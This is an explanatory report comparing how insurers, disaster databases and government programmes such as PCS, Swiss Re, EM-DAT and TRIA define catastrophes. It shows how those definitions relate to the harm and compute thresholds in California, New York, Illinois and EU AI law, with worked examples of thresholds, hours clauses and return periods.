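# Catastrophe definitions in insurance, disaster management and national risk registers, and their use in AI law

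## What a catastrophe definition is for

A catastrophe definition is a rule for deciding whether an event, or the risk of one, is bad enough to call for special treatment. Insurers, disaster agencies and governments have written such rules for decades, mostly for storms, floods, earthquakes, epidemics and industrial accidents. The rules are usually based on some combination of deaths and injuries, financial losses, strain on responders, and the likelihood of the event. Since 2024, legislators have written similar rules for advanced artificial intelligence. California defines a "catastrophic risk" from an AI model roughly as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of destroying more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident.

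Catastrophe definitions differ widely, mostly because they serve different purposes. A threshold that suits an insurance contract would be useless to a fire chief. Whether the definitions in AI law are good therefore depends on what people want to use them for.

### Severity, likelihood and the event

Severity is how much harm an event does, and likelihood is the chance that it happens within a stated period. Specialists often express likelihood as a return period, the average interval between losses of at least a given size, so a 1-in-200-year loss has a 0.5% chance of happening in any year. If the years are independent, the chance of at least one such loss in 30 years is 1 − 0.995^30, or about 14%, though people may misread the phrase to mean that the next one is 200 years away.

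People treat catastrophes as a separate category mainly because average loss, which is severity multiplied by likelihood, doesn't show how much is lost at once. A city that loses $10 million to house fires every year has the same average annual loss as a city that loses nothing in most years and $2 billion to a flood once in 200 years. An insurer can pay for the fires out of each year's premiums. The flood could bankrupt the insurer, because thousands of claims arrive in the same week from the same cause (insurers call this accumulation), and local hospitals fill up that week too.

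A threshold is the number at which a definition begins to apply, such as a death toll or a dollar amount. A trigger is the condition that sets off a consequence, such as a payment, a release of aid or a legal duty. A trigger usually includes more than a number, such as a particular cause, a time limit or an official's signature, and some triggers have no high number at all. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the California statute as reproduced in the legislation archive AGORA, requires a developer to report any loss of control of a covered model that causes the death or bodily injury of even one person.

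A threshold such as "$1 billion" is also unclear unless the definition specifies which losses count. Insured loss is what insurance policies cover, while economic loss also includes uninsured damage to things like public roads, crops and homes. Where few people buy cover, economic loss can be several times the insured loss. It is also harder to establish, because insured losses are recorded in claims and payments, while much of the rest has to be estimated. Drafters must also decide how to treat less obvious kinds of loss. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, for example, counts damage to intangible property but excludes a fall in the value of shares.

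All these quantities describe a single event. An insurer or relief agency decides whether a particular flood, with a beginning, an end and a cause, is a catastrophe. Likewise, rescuers deploy to one flood, and an insurer claims for one flood. Someone therefore has to decide where one event stops and the next begins. That decision can matter a lot, most of all under a single-incident rule, which requires all the harm counted towards a threshold to come from one event. Traffic kills far more people in a year than most floods do, yet hardly any single crash would pass a catastrophe test. The AI laws of California, New York and Illinois all contain a single-incident rule.

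### Five jobs

The simplest use of a catastrophe definition is counting. Researchers who keep disaster databases need a rule for which events to include, or they would have to record every flooded cellar. They want a threshold that is low enough to catch most of the events that matter and that stays fixed, because changing it would create a trend in the data that didn't reflect any change in disasters. Nobody gains or loses money when an event enters the database.

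Settling who pays is much more adversarial. Insurers buy their own insurance, called reinsurance, and the contract must specify in advance when the reinsurer starts paying. Both sides want a test that they can apply quickly and that the other side cannot easily manipulate. The test does not need to reflect human suffering, and a storm that kills 200 people in uninsured villages may cost reinsurers nothing.

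Governments that release aid mostly want to know whether local people can cope. A flood that overwhelms a poor rural district may barely strain a rich city, so a sensible aid rule treats the two places differently even if the flood does the same damage in both.

Planners need to define catastrophes that have not happened yet so that they can decide how many hospital beds to keep spare, how high to build a flood wall or how much capital an insurer should hold. They usually choose a scenario severe enough to stretch the system but likely enough to justify the expense of preparing for it. Likelihood hardly matters when compiling a disaster database, because the events in it have already happened.

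Lastly, a legislature can use a definition to impose duties on whoever might cause the harm, such as the operator of a dam or chemical plant. Precautions have to come before the accident, so the definition has to describe a risk and not only an event. It also has to be clear enough for a company to tell in advance whether the law covers it, since violations may lead to fines.

The definitions in AI laws mostly serve this last purpose, imposing duties, but they also help governments count events. *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment (Singer et al., 2026), describes California's law as a way of generating evidence about AI risks for later policy, and the statute requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to publish anonymised information about serious incidents every year from 2027. The two purposes conflict because a threshold high enough to spare companies needless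 paperwork may leave hardly any events to count. California partly avoids this problem by requiring reports of some incidents far below the 50-person threshold.

### One flood, five tests

Suppose a river floods a valley town after heavy rain, killing nine people. The economic loss is $1.4 billion, but few households there have flood cover, so the insured loss is only $300 million. The district owns six rescue boats and needs 30. Hydrologists judge the flood a 1-in-50-year event. The tests below are also hypothetical.

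| Job | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Count events | A database lists every flood that kills at least five people | Passes, with nine deaths |
| Settle who pays | A reinsurer pays once insured losses from one event exceed $500 million | Fails, at $300 million |
| Release aid | The national government steps in when a district cannot carry out its own rescues | Passes, 24 boats short |
| Plan capacity | Engineers build flood walls to withstand a 1-in-200-year flood | Fails, because the flood was milder than that |
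| Impose legal duties | A dam operator must publish a safety plan if a foreseeable dam failure could kill more than 50 people | The duty applied before the rain began |

Nobody here has made a mistake. The economic loss was nearly three times the reinsurer's threshold, but the contract counts insured loss, because that is what the reinsurer agreed to share. The engineers can reasonably regard the flood as routine, even though the district could not handle it.

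The dam rule differs from the other examples and is the closest to the AI laws. The operator's duty depends on what engineers can foresee if the dam breaks, so nine deaths from rainfall don't affect it, and the rule can cover a dam that has never leaked. Even if no dam has yet killed 50 people, that alone doesn't show that such a rule is pointless, although a long enough record without failures would be some evidence of how likely a failure is.

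Suppose the river rises again six days later and does another $250 million of insured damage. If the contract treats both rises as one flood, the insured loss is $550 million and the reinsurer owes money. If it treats them as two floods, neither loss reaches $500 million and the reinsurer owes nothing, even though the total damage is the same.

### The AI laws and the models they cover

Four laws matter most for the comparison:

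- California's SB 53, which the law firm Goodwin, in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), called the first frontier AI safety legislation in the United States, took effect on January 1, 2026 and binds companies that train frontier models, with heavier duties for those whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million.
- New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in its final form on March 27, 2026 according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), will bind the same two classes of company from January 1, 2027 if their models have a connection to the state.
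- Illinois's SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, copies those two classes and also takes effect on January 1, 2027, although large developers have until January 1, 2028 before they must publish safety frameworks and hire independent auditors.
- The EU AI Act is the European Union's general law on AI, and its rules for providers of the most advanced general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, with enforcement powers for the European Commission (2026) since August 2, 2026.

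The three state laws mainly require disclosure. Companies must publish an account of how they manage catastrophic risk, issue a report with each new model, and promptly report serious incidents. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), argued that these laws amount to a national standard in practice, because developers offer the same models everywhere. The EU law has stronger enforcement, since the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its global turnover or ask it to withdraw a model from the market.

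"Frontier model" ordinarily means one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Legislators needed a test that was easier to check, so the state laws use the amount of computation in training, the process in which a developer runs a model over large amounts of data and adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs improve. A general-purpose model counts as a frontier model if its training, including any later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a hundred million billion billion). The EU's basic rules cover more models. According to *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, a Commission announcement republished by PubAffairs Bruxelles, the threshold for a general-purpose model is 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the state threshold, and the extra duties apply only to the most advanced models, which may pose what the Act calls "systemic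 risk".

The 10^26 line is also a threshold, but it applies to the computation used to train a model rather than to the harm the model causes. Its main attraction is that a company can know before it starts training whether the law will apply. But computation tracks capability only loosely. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 had used less than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. backslashN noted in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, that this figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training by trial and reward. The statutes count that stage too, so the figure can be compared with their threshold.

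Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish said that a training-compute threshold of 10^26 FLOPs can miss capable models if used on its own, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June, Anthropic has recommended 10^25 instead. It expects the lower threshold to cover more of its own models than of most competitors', so the proposal does not look self-serving. Under the present rule, a company could have to give California a safety framework for its largest model but not for a smaller one that is nearly as capable, and a harm definition has no effect on a model the law does not cover.

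California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature by January 1, 2027, and every year after, on updating the definitions of "frontier model" and of the companies bound by the law. The review does not cover "catastrophic risk", so that definition's figures of 50 people and $1 billion have no comparable schedule for revision.

Those figures have since appeared in a proposal for federal law. In October 2026 TechSpot, in *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), described a confidential draft from Anthropic that would allow a model to be blocked only if it threatened more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. In California the same numbers help determine what a developer must assess and disclose. Blocking a model is a heavier restriction than requiring a report, so one would normally expect the two to start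 at different levels of harm. Using the same threshold for both may be justified, but it needs a better argument than that the threshold already exists.

### Two questions

What did the authors of the AI laws borrow from the older definitions, and where does the older model fit AI badly?

The legal texts can show that two definitions are similar, but not that one was borrowed from the other. Two committees can each settle on a round number like 50 or $1 billion without having read each other's work. Proof of borrowing has to come from drafting records, such as earlier versions of a bill or a committee analysis that cites the source.

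Recorded incidents are the most direct evidence of how well a definition fits, because we can check each incident against the various definitions. Rare events leave few records, though, so it also helps to look at how experts rate events that have not happened and at what insurers do, since insurers lose money when they misjudge a risk. Part of the difficulty is conceptual, because counting incidents cannot settle what counts as one event. A flood happens in one valley, but a flawed AI model may be running in a million places at once, and the resulting harm could be counted as one event or a million.

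## How insurers decide that an event is a catastrophe

In the United States, a storm counts as a catastrophe for most insurance purposes when Property Claim Services (PCS), a unit of the analytics firm Verisk, assigns it a serial number. PCS and its predecessors have estimated the industry's losses since 1949. Reinsurers, researchers and governments apply their own tests.

### How PCS designates and measures a catastrophe

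PCS tracks the weather across the country and contacts insurers that have customers in a storm's path. If their first reports suggest a large number of claims, PCS asks all of its roughly 150 regular contributors for data, as its head of commercial strategy, Harry White, explained in Artemis' *How PCS integrates Contributor, Verisk, and Public Data to define industry losses*. PCS then decides whether the event qualifies as a catastrophe.

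Verisk's March 2022 guide, *Everything You Need to Know about PCS*, gives two conditions for a catastrophe in the United States. PCS must expect more than $25 million of insured damage, and the event must affect a significant number of policyholders and insurers. White's version of the second condition is stricter, requiring that the event be likely to affect most of the insurance market and produce a significant number of claims. Neither version gives a number for "significant", so PCS has some discretion.

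The second condition is meant to identify events that cause losses across many policies at once. A $300 million fire at a single refinery would probably not meet it, because the loss falls on one policyholder. PCS tracks large losses of that kind through a separate service. Catastrophes can also have non-natural causes, and PCS covers explosions, civil disorder and utility failures.

Once an event has its number, PCS surveys the insurers. It aims to hear from companies that collect at least 70% of the premiums in each affected state, and then scales up what they report to cover the whole market. In the guide's example, insurers with 80% of the home insurance market report $1 billion of losses:

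$1 billion ÷ 0.80 = $1.25 billion

This assumes that the 20% of the market missing from the data had losses in proportion to its share, which is reasonable when thousands of similar houses lose their roofs. The guide scales up vehicle losses the same way, so $500 million reported by insurers with 85% of the market becomes $588 million.

Commercial property losses are harder to estimate because they are few and large, so one insurer's losses are poor evidence of another's. PCS often needs input from accountants and lawyers on individual claims. In the guide's example, insurers with 58% of the market report $1.3 billion in commercial losses. Dividing by market share would give $2.24 billion, but the guide's estimate is $1.6 billion. The three estimates total about $3.4 billion. Dividing by market share for all three would have given nearly a fifth more.

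PCS usually publishes a first estimate about two weeks after the event. It surveys larger events again and generally closes the file when two surveys in a row produce the same figure. That took four months for Hurricane Irene. It took about two years for Hurricane Katrina, partly because adjusters could not reach some of the damage and partly because of pending lawsuits. The decision to call an event a catastrophe therefore comes early and is based on a forecast, even though the size of the catastrophe may stay uncertain for a long time.

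PCS's estimates also exclude uninsured damage, publicly owned property, crops and aircraft, and its main figures exclude losses covered by the federal flood insurance programme. A river flood that ruins thousands of American homes can therefore have a rather small loss estimate.

Insurers once used loss estimates from Property Claim Services (PCS) mainly to set reserves and send out claims adjusters. PCS's decision to designate an event as a catastrophe matters more now that some financial contracts also use these estimates to determine payouts. An industry-loss warranty pays the buyer when the whole industry's loss from an event passes an agreed amount. Some catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a specified disaster happens, use the same kind of trigger. These contracts set their own thresholds, usually much higher than PCS's, but they need an independent loss estimate,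 and PCS produces one only for events it has designated as catastrophes.

### The same firm's thresholds elsewhere

The $25 million figure applies only to the United States. The table compares the 2022 guide with Verisk's current web pages on regional catastrophes and specialty losses.

| Type of event | 2022 guide | Current pages |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $25 million | $25 million |
| Canada | C$25 million | C$25 million |
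| Mexico | 300 million pesos | 300 million pesos |
| Turkey | 30 million lira | 10 million lira |
| Japan | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Rest of Asia-Pacific | $2.5 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Latin America south of Mexico | $500 million | $500 million |
| Caribbean outside US territories | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Terrorism, worldwide | $25 million | $25 million |
| Cyber catastrophe, worldwide | $250 million | $250 million |

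Only Turkey differs. A cut to a third would be strange given how much value the lira has lost, so one of the two figures may be out of date. According to the guide, the cut-off for repeat surveys in the United States was due to rise from $250 million to $400 million in 2023, but the current page still lists $250 million.

PCS's threshold in Japan is 80 times its American one, so a $1.5 billion earthquake in Japan would get no serial number, while a $26 million hailstorm in Texas could. In Asia and Latin America, PCS uses a cheaper method. It polls a panel of insurers, reinsurers, brokers and investors, then settles on a figure by expert judgment. Its 2022 guide mentioned plans to lower the Asian threshold. The threshold seems to depend at least as much on how much data PCS can collect as on how severe an event is.

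An event that crosses a border has to qualify separately in each country. If a hurricane devastates New England and then causes C$20 million of insured damage in Nova Scotia, it does not count as a catastrophe in Canada by this measure.

### When deaths don't count

On Easter Sunday 2019, suicide bombers attacked churches and hotels in Sri Lanka and killed more than 250 people. PCS considered the attacks for its global terrorism service but did not designate them because it concluded that the insured loss would be less than $25 million. It had made the same decision about an attack on a Turkish pipeline in January 2018.

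This result is sensible for the reinsurers who pay for the service, but it makes the PCS list a very poor source for studying terrorism. When Verisk published the guide, the list had only 14 attacks going back to 1992, all of which destroyed expensive, well-insured property.

The reinsurer Swiss Re runs a database that would catch the Sri Lankan attacks. Swiss Re Institute (2026), in the latest edition of its *sigma* study of catastrophes, counts an event if it meets any one of these thresholds:

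| Measure | Threshold for 2025 |
|---|---|
| Insured loss, shipping disasters | $27.4 million |
| Insured loss, aviation disasters | $54.9 million |
| Insured loss, all other events | $68.1 million |
| Economic loss | $136.3 million |
| Dead or missing | 20 people |
| Injured | 50 people |
| Homeless | 2,000 people |

The Sri Lankan bombings killed more than 12 times the number of people required for an event to count as a catastrophe, so they would have qualified whatever the insured loss. By these criteria there were 280 catastrophes in 2025, down from 338 in 2024. Of the 280, 190 were natural and 90 were man-made. Almost 18,000 people died or went missing in the 2025 catastrophes.

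An event can qualify on any one measure, which affects which parts of the world appear in the data. North America had 91 of the 280 events and 80% of the insured losses, but only 617 of the victims. Africa had 31 events and 1,481 victims, with about 0.5% of the insured losses. That share is roughly $600 million, enough for at most nine events to reach the general threshold of $68.1 million, so many of the African disasters presumably qualified through deaths, injuries or homelessness.

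Swiss Re's *sigma* figures exclude liability insurance, which pays when a policyholder has harmed somebody else, because those claims take years to settle. Swiss Re acknowledges that this understates the cost of man-made disasters. The omission would matter more for AI than for storms, since a company whose AI system injured its customers would probably be sued before it had to pay for repairs.

### What inflation does to a threshold

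The *sigma* table contains odd figures, such as $136.3 million, because Swiss Re restates past losses in current dollars using the US Consumer Price Index and sets its loss thresholds for each reporting year. PCS has kept its American threshold at $25 million since at least 2005, when Insurance Journal quoted a PCS executive describing that figure as the existing practice.

Inflation lowers a fixed threshold in real terms every year. US inflation has averaged about 2.5% a year since 2001, so prices had risen by a factor of about 1.81 (1.025^24) by 2025. A storm that did $14 million of insured damage in 2001 was too small for PCS to count as a catastrophe, but an identical storm in 2025 would do about $25.3 million of damage and could qualify. The count of catastrophes would therefore rise even if the weather, buildings and insurance policies stayed the same.

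This problem affects a Swiss Re Institute chart of the share of US homeowners' claims that came from natural catastrophes between 2001 and 2025. The institute notes under the chart that Verisk's constant $25 million threshold and changes in how many people buy earthquake and flood cover bias the estimates somewhat. The threshold should bias them upwards, since more small storms count as catastrophes over time. The institute doesn't estimate the size of this effect, which may well be modest, because the largest storms account for much of the money and would pass even a higher threshold.

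Indexing a threshold to consumer prices removes only inflation. Swiss Re puts the trend growth in global natural catastrophe losses at 5–7% a year, and part of that growth comes from people putting more valuable property in hazardous places. Losses measured against an indexed threshold still reflect this added exposure, as they should, because a hailstorm costs more over a new suburb than over a field.

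Fixed numbers are easy to remember and to put in a contract. Users of the PCS list can correct for inflation by discarding the smallest events, but a threshold set in law is harder to correct. If California does not change its $1 billion threshold for AI, 24 years of 2.5% inflation will reduce it to about $550 million in today's money.

### How contracts mark the edges of an event

Reinsurance contracts usually separate one event from the next with an hours clause, which limits a single catastrophe claim to losses within a set number of consecutive hours. The limit is commonly 72 hours for a windstorm and 168 hours for a flood, and the insurer can usually choose when the period starts.

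In the valley town, the river rose again after six days, or 144 hours. A 168-hour clause would let the insurer combine losses from the first flood with those from the first day of the second, and perhaps pass the reinsurer's threshold. Under a 72-hour clause, the floods would count as two separate losses. The insurer and reinsurer agree on an arbitrary number of hours in advance so that they don't have to argue after every storm about whether the damage came from one event or two.

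Covid-19 tested this arrangement because a pandemic has no obvious first or last hour. The French-owned insurer Covéa had covered many British nurseries against forced closure. The nurseries shut on 20 March 2020 and stayed shut until July, according to the barristers' chambers 4 Pump Court's *Property catastrophe excess of loss reinsurance* (2024). Covéa paid the claims and sought to recover the money from its reinsurers, one of which, UnipolSai, refused to pay. UnipolSai lost in arbitration and again in the High Court, according to Casemine's *Unipolsai Assicurazioni Spa v Covéa Insurance Plc*, and then went to the Court of Appeal.

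In *UnipolSai Assicurazioni SpA v Covéa Insurance plc*, as summarised by Estates Gazette, the first of two main disputes was whether a "catastrophe" had to be a sudden and violent event capable of causing damage. The Court of Appeal dismissed the appeal, so a disease outbreak could qualify. Reinsurers had sold catastrophe cover for generations, but the law firm HFW, in *Reinsurance catastrophes and hours clauses the Court of Appeal weighs in*, described the case as the first in which English courts had considered what the word means.

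In the other dispute, UnipolSai argued that the hours clause limited its liability to losses from the first 168 hours, although the nurseries kept losing money for months. The court instead treated each nursery's loss as arising when the nursery closed, much as an insurer treats six months of hotel bills after a house fire as part of the loss from the fire. If a nursery closed within the 168 hours, its later losses counted too.

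HFW cautioned that future cases will still depend on their facts and the policy wording. But the decision makes an hours clause a weaker limit than it appears, because the clause restricts when a loss may begin, and a loss that begins within the set period can keep growing long afterwards.

### Cyber catastrophes and the common cause

Hours clauses work well enough for storms, because the damage from one storm is close together in time and space. But a single piece of malicious software can go unnoticed for months, then shut down a hospital in Leeds and a warehouse in Ohio on different days.

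PCS therefore wrote a different definition for cyber catastrophes. An attack or accident qualifies if it is expected to cause the industry at least $250 million of insured loss, ten times the American threshold for storms, and if the loss affects more than one insurer and more than one policyholder. The acts behind the loss count as one event "regardless of time and place" if they share "a common source, cause, scenario, or mechanism".

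Suppose a supplier sends out a faulty update to payroll software, and over two months it disables 3,000 companies in 40 countries, costing insurers $90,000 per company. The total of $270 million would make this a cyber catastrophe, even though no single company's loss was remarkable. A 72-hour clause would have included only a fraction of the damage. The definition works here because it covers what insurers fear, a fault in something that all their customers use.

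Its weakness is that almost any two losses have something in common. If three criminal gangs independently exploit the same flaw in an email program, the "mechanism" is arguably the same. If they use the same technique on different flaws, the case for one event is weaker but still plausible. PCS handles this by reserving the decision to its own "sole judgment". That is acceptable for a data service, whose subscribers know the terms and can cancel, but a company facing a fine would reasonably want a more definite test.

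This is the insurance definition closest to the case of a flawed AI model running in many businesses at once, but PCS wrote it for computer systems generally, and it measures only insured loss.

### The UK's scale for cyber events

The Cyber Monitoring Centre, which began rating events in the UK in February 2025, uses categories instead of a single cut-off. The insurance industry set it up as an independent non-profit body, according to *Recording*, a launch notice from the defence think tank RUSI. A committee of outside experts assigns each event a category from one to five, much as meteorologists do for hurricanes.

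An event must meet three conditions before it receives a rating. The Independent's *UK to get new cyber attack severity rating system* listed them as a potential cost above £100 million, an effect on multiple organisations, and enough information for a proper assessment. A very harmful event can therefore go unrated if too little is known about it.

The committee then uses a grid with two measures (IT Brew, *UK's CMC to rank cyber incident severity*, 2025). One is the number of organisations that lost at least £1,000 in their UK operations. The other is their total financial loss, including business interruption, response costs and extortion payments but not regulatory fines. Category 5 requires more than 136,000 affected organisations and more than £5 billion of losses. Unlike PCS, the Centre also counts uninsured losses.

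Computer Weekly reported that the Centre rated two major events from 2025. Attacks on the retailers Marks & Spencer and the Co-op together made a Category 2 event, with costs between £270 million and £440 million. An attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover was Category 3, at £1.9 billion. For both ratings, the Centre had to decide what to count as one event. It combined the attacks on the two retailers, which it could have rated separately. The hackers in the Jaguar Land Rover case broke into only one company, but the shutdown hurt its suppliers and dealers, and the Centre evidently treats such knock-on losses as part of the event. *Cyber attack on JLR triggers £1.9bn economic impact* (2025), from the car dealers' association NFDA, puts the number of affected organisations at more than 5,000.

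Ratings like these can correct the impression left by news coverage. When the Centre tested its method in 2024, it found that some of the most discussed attacks were not the most damaging to the British economy. Computer Weekly gave the example of the 2023 attack on the file-transfer service MOVEit, which exposed the personal data of about 64 million people. A scale based only on financial loss will rank such an attack low, because most victims of a data leak are individuals, not organisations, and lose less than £1,000.

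Few insurance payments depend on the categories yet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Category Three Cyber Hurricane* argued that they could, for example if an insurer excluded Category 5 events from its policies or a reinsurer began paying at a given category. This would be clearer than most existing policy wording. It would also put a lot of pressure on the committee, because moving an event from Category 4 to Category 5 could shift billions of pounds between parties.

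### Terrorism and the government's signature

In the United States, a politician decides whether a terrorist attack counts as a catastrophe for insurance purposes. Insurers generally covered terrorism at no extra charge until the attacks of September 11, 2001, which cost them about $59 billion in 2024 dollars. When they then began to exclude it, Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, which requires insurers to offer terrorism cover to businesses and commits the government to sharing very large losses.

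The promise applies only after the Treasury Secretary certifies an act of terrorism. The Federal Insurance Office's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) lists the conditions. The act must be violent or dangerous, must cause damage in the United States (with exceptions for some aircraft, ships and diplomatic missions), and must form part of an effort to coerce the American public or government. The Secretary must consult the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security, and cannot certify an act that causes less than $5 million of property and casualty insurance losses. There is no minimum number of deaths, and an act that causes smaller losses cannot be certified however many people it kills.

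After an act is certified, the government pays only if insured losses from certified acts exceed $200 million across the industry in the same calendar year, a threshold the Act calls the program trigger. Each insurer then bears a deductible equal to 20% of its relevant premiums from the previous year, and the government pays 80% of its losses above that. Suppose an attack causes $1 billion of insured losses, of which $600 million falls on an insurer with $2 billion in relevant premiums. The insurer bears the first $400 million. The government pays 80% of the remaining $200 million, or $160 million, and the insurer pays the other $40 million. The programme caps total payments at $100 billion a year.

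The $5 million test measures the size of the attack, so it includes losses that policyholders bear themselves, such as deductibles. The $200 million trigger counts only what insurers owe, but it adds up every certified attack in the year, so several medium-sized attacks could together release money that none would have released alone.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Reauthorization of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002*, published in September 2025, the Treasury had certified no attack and made no payments. The programme may still have achieved its purpose, since businesses can buy terrorism insurance again. But nobody knows how well the certification test works, and no decided cases show how a Secretary would treat an attacker with unclear motives or a loss close to $5 million.

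Congress raised the trigger from $50 million in 2006 to $100 million in 2007, and then in steps to $200 million in 2020, but it has left the $5 million minimum unchanged since 2002. The U.S. House of Representatives' *TRIA Program Reauthorization Act of 2026* (2026) would raise the minimum to $10 million from 2029. At 2.5% inflation, $5 million in 2002 is equivalent to about $9.7 million in 2029, so the bill would do little more than restore the minimum's original real value.

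The federal terrorism insurance programme ends on December 31, 2027, unless it is extended. The House passed its extension bill by 373 votes to 15 in June 2026. In September, the Senate approved a version that keeps the programme's existing structure (Real Estate Roundtable, *Reauthorizing Federal Terrorism Insurance*). The two chambers still had to reconcile their bills when Rosanes (2026) reported on the Senate vote in *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*.

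### Likelihood as insurers use it

None of the tests so far uses return periods. Insurers need them to decide how much capital to hold.

The main European standard is Solvency II, the European Union's law on insurers' capital. It requires an insurer to hold enough capital to have a 99.5% chance of surviving the coming year, which corresponds to a 1-in-200-year loss. The calculation combines all the insurer's quantifiable risks, including catastrophes and falling investments.

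Few insurers have useful records going back even 100 years, so they estimate a 1-in-200-year loss with a catastrophe model, a computer program that simulates thousands of years of storms and earthquakes and calculates what each year would cost. Suppose a model simulates 10,000 years for one insurer and ranks them from most to least expensive. A loss that is reached or exceeded once in 200 years should occur in 10,000 ÷ 200 = 50 of them, so the insurer uses the cost of the 50th most expensive year. If that year costs $800 million and the average year costs $60 million, the insurer needs capital for a loss much closer to $800 million.

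An insurer that holds exactly enough for a 1-in-200-year loss has a 0.5% chance of running out of money in a given year. If 100 such insurers had independent losses, the chance that at least one would run out in a given year would be 1 − 0.995^100, or about 39%. Real losses aren't independent, because one hurricane can cause losses for many insurers at once. Failures would therefore be more likely to come in clusters, with long quiet periods between them, which is a large part of why regulators worry about accumulation.

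Verisk's *Global insured catastrophe losses now expected to average $171 billion annually* puts the 1-in-100-year insured loss worldwide at $477 billion and the 1-in-250-year loss at $606 billion. These figures are totals for a year, so a year with no giant hurricane could reach them through a long run of thunderstorms, which account for 40% of the modelled risk. Insurers also calculate return periods for single events, and the two kinds of figure can differ a lot, so "a 1-in-100-year loss" is ambiguous unless it is clear whether it refers to a year's total or a single event.

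The accuracy of a return period also depends on the model used to calculate it. Modellers use PCS estimates to check whether their simulated storms cost about as much as real ones. For hazards with hardly any past losses, including AI, they have little to check against, so a 1-in-200-year figure would mostly reflect their assumptions.

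## How disaster agencies define disasters and catastrophes

Disaster agencies define disasters mostly by their effects on people, because they have to help whoever needs it, whereas an insurer can ignore a flood that damages nothing it has insured. Some definitions count harm, usually in deaths and injuries. Others use a capacity test, which compares the harm with what a community can handle by itself. Officials who start from a capacity test usually end up wanting a number too, so the two approaches are more similar than they look.

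### Ten deaths or a hundred people in need

EM-DAT is one of the most comprehensive databases of disasters worldwide. A research centre at the Université catholique de Louvain in Belgium set it up in 1988, originally with the World Health Organization, according to Delforge, a member of its team. Under EM-DAT's *Entry Criteria*, a natural or technological disaster goes into the database if it meets at least one of these conditions:

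- At least ten people are dead or missing.
- At least 100 people are injured, homeless or otherwise affected.
- A government declares an emergency or calls for international assistance.

"Affected" people are those who need immediate help. There is no minimum financial loss, although the compilers record losses where they can. For older events without good figures, they also accept looser criteria, such as the event being the worst disaster in a country.

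A flood that kills nine people does not meet the first condition, which requires at least ten deaths. It still qualifies as a disaster if 100 people need immediate help or if an emergency is declared.

EM-DAT's thresholds are low compared with those of Swiss Re's database, which requires 20 deaths or 2,000 homeless people for an event to count on those measures. Low thresholds suit EM-DAT's main purpose, which is to support humanitarian work. ClimaHealth gives the example of a government that wants to know whether floods or earthquakes do more harm to its people. If most floods in that country killed a dozen people and drove a few hundred from their homes, a threshold of 50 deaths would remove nearly all the floods from the data, and earthquakes would look like the only hazard worth preparing for.

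EM-DAT's *Data Structure and Content Description* limits technological disasters to unintentional accidents and excludes conflict, violence and terrorism. The 2019 bombings in Sri Lanka fall outside EM-DAT because they were deliberate, whereas PCS left them out because the insured loss was too small. Under EM-DAT's rule, an accident caused by a faulty AI system could count, but a deliberate attack carried out with the help of AI would not, however many people it killed.

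EM-DAT treats borders more sensibly than PCS does. A flood that hits both Belgium and Germany is one disaster with one identifying number, and each country gets its own row in the public table. (Anyone who counts rows will therefore find more disasters than there were.)

Epidemics fit the criteria badly. Influenza kills more than ten people in most countries every winter, but few people would call every flu season a disaster. PreventionWeb's *What makes an epidemic a disaster* describes a survey of experts, who agreed that epidemics should count as disasters but had trouble setting a threshold. They favoured deaths and confirmed cases as the main indicators. They also agreed that disruption to society, especially to health care, helps determine whether an epidemic is a disaster, and this criterion is close to a capacity test.

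EM-DAT formally defines a disaster as an event that "overwhelms local capacity" and makes outside help necessary, but its first two entry criteria do not measure capacity. An air crash that kills 12 people near a large city meets the ten-death criterion, even though the city's hospitals can easily cope. The death count is a substitute for a measure of capacity and is easier to obtain. A researcher in Belgium can usually find out how many people died in a flood in Mozambique, but would struggle to find out how many ambulances the district had.

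EM-DAT's threshold of ten deaths has a clear advantage over the $25 million threshold that PCS uses, because inflation does not affect it. PreventionWeb's *EM-DAT and quantitative analysis* praises the database but questions whether its data are good enough to measure trends. According to EM-DAT's documentation, records from before 2000 are of lower quality, and an empty cell can mean either no harm or no information. A rise in recorded disasters since the 1980s may therefore be partly due to more complete recording.

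### Legal definitions and the capacity to cope

The *Sendai Framework Terminology on Disaster Risk Reduction*, maintained by the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), defines a disaster as a "serious disruption of the functioning of a community or a society at any scale". The disruption must come from a hazardous event interacting with people's exposure, vulnerability and capacity, and it must lead to human, material, economic or environmental losses. Governments use this definition when they report progress on the Sendai Framework, an international agreement.

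The UN's 2009 definition of a disaster also required that losses exceed the community's ability to cope using its own resources. In the current definition, which the General Assembly adopted in 2017, this is no longer a requirement, and only a note says that the effects "may test or exceed" a community's capacity. If an earthquake closes a rich city for a month but the city manages its own recovery, the older definition arguably excludes the earthquake and the newer one includes it. Capacity still affects how much disruption there is.

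The UN definition also covers disasters that emerge gradually, such as droughts and rising seas. An hours clause in a reinsurance contract would be poorly suited to these.

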